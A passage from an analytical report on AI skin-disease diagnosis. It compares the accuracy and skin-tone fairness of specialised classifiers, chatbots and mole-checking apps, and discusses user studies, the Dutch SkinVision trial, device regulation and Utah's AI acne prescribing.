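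By that standard, the oldest attempt has some of the best results. In 2022, Daneshjou and colleagues further trained two specialised classifiers on DDI. The table shows AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Classifier | Types I–II, before | Types I–II, after | Types V–VI, before | Types V–VI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

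Both classifiers improved on both groups, but far more on dark skin, which closed the gap. They also outperformed the three dermatologists on dark skin. The test photographs came from DDI itself, so some of the improvement may come from learning how Stanford's clinics photograph lesions. Some may also come from the rare cancers among the added examples.

The same researchers tried training methods designed to make DeepDerm fairer without adding DDI's photographs, but the gap did not narrow. They concluded that the main problem was a lack of varied training photographs.

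In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, classifiers trained on equal numbers of pictures from three skin-type groups could still be biased. Training a separate classifier for each group raised AUROC in all three and narrowed the gap between them. But this requires somebody to assign each patient to a group before choosing a classifier, and even dermatologists often disagree about skin type.

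The descriptions attached to training pictures can also bias a model. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examined a model trained on human annotations of features such as redness. Among pictures of the same disease, the odds that annotators had recorded redness were about a sixth as high on dark skin as on light skin (an odds ratio of 0.17). The model reproduced most of this difference on new pictures, with an odds ratio of 0.25, although nobody gave it the patients' skin types. The annotators may have accurately described what they could see, but a model that learns from such descriptions will tend to miss inflammation they could not see, however many pictures of dark skin it is trained on.

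### The retrained SkinGPT-4 models

After their dermatologists had rated SkinGPT-4's replies on SCIN, Nijjer and colleagues tried to improve the dermatology model. They selected 600 SCIN cases spread evenly over the six Fitzpatrick types and repeated cases of the less common diseases during training. They left the image encoder unchanged and added a small network that chose among six diseases, which made the result closer to a specialised classifier than to a chatbot.

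The paper reports 80.95% accuracy for the retrained model. This matches 17 correct answers out of 21, or 34 out of 42, so the test set may have been very small. With 21 cases, there would be only three or four for each skin type.

The paper gives the best model a "parity" score for each skin type, ranging from 0.76 for type III to 0.90 for types V and VI. It defines parity as a difference in the percentage of correct diagnoses. By that definition, 0.90 would be a very large difference, but the paper presents it as a good result, so the scores look more like accuracy. If they are accuracy scores, the model did best on the darkest skin and worst on type III.

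Even on that reading, the results don't show whether retraining closed the gap. The original model wrote free text, while the new models had the easier task of choosing from a short list, and the paper doesn't report the original model's scores by skin type on that easier task. The fairness figures also conflict. The abstract gives an average parity of 0.75 and a largest difference of 0.21, while the results section gives 0.531 and 0.50.

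### SkinGPT-R1's separate experts

SkinGPT-R1, Shen and colleagues' dermatology model, uses a softer version of the separate-classifier idea. It contains eight small networks, called experts, and a router that picks two of them for each piece of the input. The router adds scores based on what the picture shows to scores based on an estimate of the patient's skin colour, so photographs of dark and light skin can use different experts without anyone labelling the patient. The developers trained only 4.6 million of the model's 8.3 billion parameters.

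The skin-colour estimate is crude. An algorithm sorted the training pictures into 12 colours, which the developers merged into three classes labelled Caucasian, Asian and African. Skin colour varies widely within each of those populations. The colour algorithm that Groh and colleagues tested also disagreed with dermatologists more often than it agreed.

Shen and colleagues judged fairness by each model's accuracy on its worst skin-type group:

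| Model | Fitzpatrick17k, worst group | DDI, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| SkinGPT-R1 | 41.4% (type I) | 7.1% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 28.1% (type VI) | – |
| LLaVA-Med | 9.8% (type VI) | 1.4% (types V–VI) |

On Fitzpatrick17k, SkinGPT-R1's worst group scored higher than either rival's worst group, and its accuracy on types V and VI was about 25 points higher than MedGemma's. It was still about 14 points less accurate on type I than on type V. Shen and colleagues present this difference as evidence that their design reduces bias, but it could also be seen as bias against very pale skin. Type I scores for the other models are not reported, so it is unclear whether SkinGPT-R1 is less accurate than they are on light skin.

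The "five-fold relative improvement" on DDI is correct but means little in practice. In a group of about 200 photographs, the number of correct answers rose from three to about fifteen, so the model still missed 93% of diagnoses, too many to be useful to that skin group.

The best evidence for the design is that removing the experts reduced accuracy most on skin types V and VI. This comparison kept the training pictures the same, so it is more informative than one with MedGemma, which was trained on different data. It doesn't fully settle the earlier worry that some test pictures of dark skin were also in the training data, because extra experts could help a model memorise those pictures. Repeating the test on photographs the model can't have seen would settle it.

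### GPT-5.5 with specialised classifiers

A small classifier beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in Lynch's test, so an obvious next step is to let a general-purpose model use one. In *GPT Fusion*, Frederickson, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the results from two specialised systems but none of the photographs. One was ResNet-50, trained on MILK10k to recognise 48 diagnoses. The other, which won a public competition, was an ensemble of 90 models trained to detect melanoma. The prompt told GPT-5.5 to trust the ensemble more on melanoma and ResNet-50 more on other diseases.

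The researchers tested this on 1,009 lesions from Derm7pt, a collection that neither system had trained on. Each lesion has a close-up photograph and a dermoscopic image. These are the results for telling malignant lesions from benign ones:

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, from the images | 62.0% | 84.2% | 53.0% | 0.806 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 69.9% | 0.760 |
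| Ensemble of 90 models | 84.1% | 74.7% | 88.0% | 0.859 |
| GPT-5.5, from the classifiers' results | 82.6% | 83.9% | 82.0% | 0.894 |

The percentages imply about 290 cancers and 720 harmless lesions. When GPT-5.5 worked from the classifiers' results, its false alarms fell from about 337 to 129, and it still flagged about 245 of the cancers. Its first diagnosis was right 69.8% of the time, up from 42.7%.

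It is less clear how much GPT-5.5 contributed. On melanoma alone, the combination was right 86.9% of the time and the ensemble 87.3%, so GPT-5.5 did not improve accuracy. For all cancers, the combination caught about 27 more than the ensemble and raised about 43 more false alarms. The ensemble had learned to detect only melanoma, so adding almost any classifier that recognises other cancers should help. Frederickson and colleagues did not compare GPT-5.5 with a simple weighted average of the two systems' scores, which would have shown whether a language model was needed.

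They also report no results by skin tone, so it's unclear whether the combination narrows or widens any gap. GPT-5.5 can't correct the classifier's errors on dark skin because it isn't given the images. This would be hard to test on existing collections. DDI has enough dark skin but lacks the dermoscopic images the ensemble needs. MILK10k has skin tone labels and both kinds of image, but ResNet-50 was trained on it.

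## Patients who diagnose themselves from phone photographs

The tests so far score only the model's answer. They leave out what patients at home decide to tell the chatbot, which of its suggestions they believe, and whether they then see a doctor.

More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). A quarter of its 800 million regular users, about 200 million people, do so each week. Many of their questions are not about symptoms. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that users ask 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance alone, and that others want help with medical bills. None of the big chatbot companies appears to have published how many people send photographs of their skin. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's daily health users did, that would be 40,000 people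 a day.

Surveys differ widely on how many people ask AI about their health. Bove (2026), in *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor*, reports an OpenAI survey in which three in five Americans said they had recently used AI for health questions. Axios says the survey covered ChatGPT users, and if so, the share among all Americans must be lower. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite earlier surveys in which one in six American adults asked a chatbot about health at least once a month. In a survey from India, *How Indian Dermatologists are Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Practice* (2026), dermatologists who used AI were more likely than those who didn't to report concern about patients diagnosing themselves.

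### The chatbot alone and the person using it

Bean and colleagues tested whether chatbots help the public identify medical conditions and decide what to do about them. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten invented cases, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants then chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. One group of doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and another had listed the relevant conditions.

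The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full text of each case directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
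|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer named one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

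People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 47% of the other group's were. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, and all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

GPT-4o scored 29 percentage points lower in conversation with participants than when working alone, mainly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in only 7 of those did the participant mention more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how usefully the model could reply.

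At least another 31 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were right, barely better than choosing from the model's suggestions at random. Two participants appear to have trusted the model because it seemed human or confident. Confidence is a poor guide, since the models that Dolphin and Knowles tested on skin photographs were almost equally confident about easy and hard cases.

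The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These results come from written cases and 2024 models, so the gap may be a different size with photographs and current models. A photograph should reduce the first loss, because a patient doesn't have to describe what a rash looks like, but it can't show that the rash itches or that it began two days after a new medicine. Photographs don't obviously reduce the second loss. In the test by Bhagwat and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.2 had the right diagnosis in its top three for 45.4% of the DDI photographs and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 53.5%. Each model ranked the right diagnosis second or third for about 22% of the photographs, so a patient would have had to choose it over a wrong one ranked higher.

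Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of participants using them got the matching case right. Simulated patients played by GPT-4o named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different cases. Testing a skin chatbot on simulated patients would probably overstate how well it works for real ones.

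Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial in which people sent a chatbot photographs of their own skin. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) gave 50 members of the public a skin cancer task with help from AI. They came largely from student mailing lists and newsletters, and their average age was 26, so they were unlike most people who get skin cancer.

### Doctors with a specialised classifier

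The evidence on doctors is better. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed photographs to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors, among others, in 39 countries. The 364 photographs covered 46 diseases, but 78% showed one of eight diseases, including eczema, Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma. Doctors typed up to three diagnoses, then saw one suggestion from a specialised classifier, which they could ignore, add to their list or put first.

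The classifier's suggestion was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across Fitzpatrick types. Some doctors instead got a version in which the researchers had replaced many of the wrong suggestions with right ones, raising accuracy to 84%. The table shows results with the original version on the eight main diseases.

| | Dermatologists | Primary-care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, without help | 27% | 13% |
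| First diagnosis right, with help | 36% | 22% |
| Any of three diagnoses right, without help | 37% | 17% |
| Any of up to four diagnoses right, with help | 60% | 47% |

The extra guess explains almost none of the gain in the last row. When the researchers let the classifier's suggestion replace the third diagnosis instead of adding a fourth, the figures were still 59% and 46%. But these figures cover only the diseases the classifier was trained to identify. It grouped the other 38 diseases as "other", so it would have helped less with a normal mix of patients.

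Without the classifier's suggestions, doctors overall were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin (types V and VI) than on light skin (types I to IV in this study). The suggestions widened the gap by five percentage points among primary-care doctors (p = 0.008 for the first diagnosis) but did not widen it significantly among dermatologists.

The suggestions appear to have helped primary-care doctors on dark skin too, though less than on light skin. Their accuracy rose by nine points on average, while the gap between light and dark skin grew by five. If about a third of the pictures showed dark skin, as the near-even spread of skin types implies, accuracy rose by roughly six points on dark skin and eleven on light skin.

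The classifier was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, so the extra gap must have come from how the doctors used it. Groh and colleagues propose that doctors consider a disease when the classifier suggests it, and that primary-care doctors know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. They did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that, without help, primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light.

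Patients know less than primary-care doctors about how diseases look on any skin, so a chatbot that scored equally well on light and dark skin could still lead to unequal results across skin tones when patients use it. This is a guess extrapolated from doctors to patients, and it may not hold, because patients know their own skin and many will have seen the same rash before.

Small design choices made a bigger difference than skin tone. When the button that put the suggestion first was at the bottom of the list instead of the top, the accuracy of the first diagnosis was 12 points lower for dermatologists and 7 points lower for primary-care doctors. The order in which a chatbot lists its diagnoses might affect patients just as much.

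### What a cancer warning means at home

Suppose 1,000 people each photograph a spot that worries them, and 20 of the spots are cancers. Assume the chatbot does as well as ChatGPT 5.2 did on DDI, with a sensitivity of 67.3% and a specificity of 42.5%. It flags about 13 of the 20 cancers. It also flags 57.5% of the 980 harmless spots, or about 564. The positive predictive value, with *p* as the share of spots that are cancer, is:

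PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

= 13.5 / (13.5 + 563.5) = 2.3%

Each of the 1,000 people had a 2% risk of cancer before asking the model. About one warning in 43 is right, so the people who are warned have a 2.3% risk. Of the other 423, who are reassured, between six and seven have cancer, or 1.5%. Both figures are so close to the original 2% that neither answer should change anybody's plans much.

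The next table repeats the calculation with other figures. The second row uses Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on DDI, and the last three use invented ones.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Cancers flagged, of 20 | Harmless spots flagged, of 980 | Warnings that are right | Risk after a reassuring answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.3% and 42.5% (ChatGPT 5.2) | 13 | 564 | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| 81.3% and 22.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 16 | 756 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
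| 67.3% and 90% | 13 | 98 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 50% and 42.5% | 10 | 564 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| 50% and 90% | 10 | 98 | 9% | 1.1% |

Gemini detects more cancers than ChatGPT, but its reassuring answers are slightly more likely to be wrong. It gives them to only 228 people, nearly four of whom have cancer.

The real figures at home could be much better than those in the first two rows, because people also photograph ordinary freckles and plainly harmless moles. A model should find these easier, and a biopsied collection such as DDI mostly lacks them. If specificity rose to 90%, one warning in eight would be right, and a reassuring answer would cut the risk by almost two thirds.

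Sensitivity could instead be lower, because cancers photographed at home may be earlier and smaller than those a doctor has already noticed, and the pictures may be blurrier. The 2% cancer rate is also an assumption. At SCIN's rate of 0.85%, only about one in 100 ChatGPT warnings would be correct.

Lower sensitivity on darker skin would do more harm than the size of the drop suggests. A program that flagged 57.5% of all photographs at random would catch 57.5% of the cancers and have the same specificity as ChatGPT 5.2. So if ChatGPT's sensitivity on dark skin were ten points lower than its average, its warnings would carry no information. At 50% sensitivity, they would be misleading, because a person it reassured would be more likely to have cancer (2.3%) than a person it warned (1.7%). Bhagwat and colleagues did not publish the warnings by skin type, so 50% is only an illustration. It is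 plausible, though, since even dermatologists caught only 40% of DDI's cancers on types V and VI, many of which were rare kinds.

### Ten apps and a year with SkinVision

Many people check moles with apps made for the purpose. A team led by Murad Alam of Northwestern University tested ten such apps that were available in April 2026, and the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study on December 1. *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи* (Гоменюк, 2026), a Russian news report, gives the main figures. The team ran two photographs from each of 193 patients, all with at least one confirmed skin lesion, through every app. For cancers and precancers, sensitivity ranged from 42.2% to 96.4% and specificity from 0% to about 80%. Two apps had a sensitivity of at least 90%, but no app did well on both measures.

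The spread was even wider for melanoma. Two apps caught all 20 melanomas, but their specificity was no more than 15%. Another missed all 20, according to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026). An app that catches 20 out of 20 could still have a true sensitivity as low as 83%, and even a perfect score is unimpressive with so many false alarms. In the example above, an app that flagged all 20 cancers at a specificity of 15% would also flag 833 harmless spots, so only 2.3% of its warnings would be correct, the same as for ChatGPT 5.2.

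Neither news report gives results by skin tone or describes the models behind the apps. The study included only 20 melanomas, too few to reliably compare melanoma sensitivity across skin tones.

Angela Lamb, a dermatologist who did not work on the study, warned in an ABC News interview that the apps can cause both false reassurance and needless anxiety. She advised people not to use them even to decide which spots matter. She suggested the standard checklist for moles instead, which covers asymmetry, an uneven border, uneven colour, a diameter larger than a pea, and change over weeks or months. A single photograph can't show change over time, though a chatbot could ask about it.

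MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports on SPOT, a Dutch trial that measured what happens when people have an app for a year, which accuracy figures alone don't show. The researchers invited about 226,000 adults with the same health insurer, and just over 19,000 agreed to take part. One group got free access to SkinVision, an app that uses a specialised classifier to rate a spot as low, medium or high risk and is supported by a team of dermatologists. The researchers told everyone else to see their general practitioner about any spot that worried them.

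| Share of participants, over 12 months | With the app | Without the app | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma diagnosed | 0.26% | 0.31% | 0.68 |
| Any skin cancer diagnosed | 2.66% | 2.27% | 0.10 |
| Precancerous lesion diagnosed | 6.9% | 6.3% | 0.23 |
| Healthcare visit for a harmless lesion | 3.9% | 2.6% | under 0.001 |

The app led about 13 more people in every 1,000 to see a doctor about something harmless, and it did not clearly find more cancer. The cancer finding is less certain. If the two groups were the same size, there were only about 25 melanomas in one and 29 in the other, and the app could have raised melanoma diagnoses by up to a third without it showing up in the trial. SkinVision supported the trial and had an interest in a good result, so bias in its favour is unlikely to explain the disappointing outcome.

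Marlies Wakkee, who led the study, suspects the control group was unusually alert to skin problems. Participants knew the study was about checking skin lesions, and they were nearly three times as likely to be diagnosed with a cancer or precancer as people who had ignored the invitation (6.7% against 2.4%). The study therefore tested whether the app helped people who were already inclined to see a doctor. It might help other people more, if they used it. When Dutch insurers offered SkinVision to 2.2 million customers, about 1% took it up.

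The extra visits are to be expected, given how many false alarms SkinVision is likely to raise. In two earlier studies, it had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78% for cancers and precancers, according to Physics World. That is far better than ChatGPT 5.2 did on DDI, though the lesions were different. Even so, if 2% of the spots that people photograph are cancers or precancers, 93% of SkinVision's alarms would be false.

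### Disclaimers, device rules and acne prescriptions in Utah

OpenAI's developer documentation advises against using its models for medical advice, yet the company promotes ChatGPT as an ally in healthcare. It also marketed GPT-5 as especially good at health questions, according to The Decoder, and released a promotional video that leaves out the risks. The Decoder adds that many people probably use weaker versions of the models, such as the lighter one that runs voice mode. Those people would then get worse answers than tests of the strongest model suggest.

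The models give diagnoses despite the warning in their documentation. ChatGPT and Gemini answered every request from Bhagwat and colleagues, although the prompt described each model as a dermatology diagnostic assistant, which may have made refusals less likely. The researchers also cut disclaimers from the replies before scoring them and did not keep the originals. Nobody can now check how often the replies included advice to see a doctor, which may matter more to a patient than the diagnosis.

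In the United States and the European Union, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis. An app that claims to check moles for cancer therefore falls under device rules. A general-purpose chatbot whose maker disclaims medical use may not, even if it gives the same answer about the same photograph. This gives companies a legal reason to keep the disclaimers, whatever their advertising suggests.

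Regulation has not always meant strict checks. In 2020, Physics World reported that European rules placed skin cancer apps in the lowest risk class, along with plasters and reading glasses. At the time, no such app had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applied a stricter process. Munz (2024), in *Concerns About AI-Based Dermatologic Mobile Apps*, reports that none of the AI skin apps available to download had FDA approval by March 2024.

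A task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology later reviewed dermatology apps in the Apple and Google stores. Only 20% had a link to research in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, Dermatology Times reports, and that research included just five randomised trials. The task force also found that many apps were unclear about their European safety marking and how they handle personal data. A patient would have trouble telling a well-tested app from the rest.

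In November 2026, Utah became the first state to let an AI program diagnose acne and send the prescription to a pharmacy without a doctor's visit, according to *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026). Acne is a sensible place to start because it is common, seldom dangerous and easy to recognise. When Groh and colleagues used a picture of acne as an attention check, 98% of the dermatologists and primary-care doctors identified it correctly, though they did badly on most of the other pictures.

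Diagnosis, however, is easier than prescribing safely in such a program. Some acne drugs can harm a fetus, so a safe prescription requires information about pregnancy that a photograph cannot provide. An irritating cream can also worsen the dark marks that acne leaves on darker skin. A test of the Utah program that counted only correct diagnoses would miss both problems.

### When there is no dermatologist nearby

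Most of these comparisons hold the chatbot to the standard of a dermatologist, whom many patients can't see. People use ChatGPT for health questions especially often in "hospital deserts" and after clinics close, according to Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026). Some users told OpenAI that they use it to diagnose themselves or manage their own care when they can't easily get to a doctor. For them, a fairer comparison would be between the chatbot and what they would do without it.

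Neither randomised trial with the public found a benefit from using AI. In one, participants with a search engine named more relevant conditions than those with a chatbot. In the other, Dutch adults without SkinVision had about as many cancers diagnosed as those with it. But both trials took place in countries where most people can see a general practitioner, so they don't show what would happen where people would otherwise wait months or do nothing, which is where the argument for chatbots is strongest.

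Whether a chatbot helps or harms a person can depend on what they would have done without it. If none of the 20 people with cancer in the earlier example had planned to see a doctor, ChatGPT's warning would give about 13 of them a reason to go, and the other 7 would be no worse off. If all 20 had planned to go, the warnings would add nothing, and the 7 who got a reassuring answer might change their minds. Wakkee's team asked 50 patients who wanted to see their general practitioner what they would do if the app rated their spot low risk, and half said they would stay at home. At that rate, three or four of those 7 would put off seeing a doctor about a cancer. Wakkee's team is now following what people do, since their predictions may be wrong.

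False alarms also do more harm in remote places. At the accuracy measured on DDI, ChatGPT would flag about 42 harmless spots for every cancer. If the nearest biopsy is a day's journey away, most of those journeys would be unnecessary, and a clinic that sees few patients a week could spend its time on people with nothing wrong. A warning is also of little use to someone who can't get a biopsy or treatment.

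Self-diagnosis from photographs is easier to justify for rashes than for possible melanomas. Rashes make up most of what people photograph, many can be treated with cheap creams, and a wrong guess is usually less dangerous than a missed melanoma. When the diagnosis was fairly clear, Gemini 3 Flash Preview agreed with dermatologists on photographs from the public about as often as the dermatologists agreed with one another. Someone with an itchy, ring-shaped rash and no doctor nearby could reasonably ask it whether the rash looks like ringworm. The exceptions are conditions such as severe drug reactions, where a delay of hours matters. GPT-4.1 flagged only 36% of urgent hospital cases from photographs alone.

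Many of the places with the fewest dermatologists are in sub-Saharan Africa, where most patients have dark skin. So there is often the least evidence that chatbots work for the people who could benefit most from them. *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda* tested an existing specialised system on pictures from a Ugandan telemedicine platform in early 2018, and argues for more diverse training data. The researchers left out blurred and badly framed pictures and cropped others to centre on one condition, whereas a patient's own photographs would not be screened or cropped this way.

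Giving the tool to a local doctor or nurse avoids some of these problems, because they can examine the patient and ask about medicines. In the 2024 experiment by Groh and colleagues, primary-care doctors using the classifier that was right 47% of the time were still five percentage points less accurate than dermatologists working without help. With the artificial version that was right 84% of the time, they were four points more accurate. LaGrego also reports that a specialised model outperformed less experienced clinicians but not experts, although it had dermoscopic images. A good enough tool could therefore make up for a missing dermatologist when a local doctor has only a picture to go on. But no real system achieved the 84% accuracy, and the ordinary classifier helped primary-care doctors less on dark skin.
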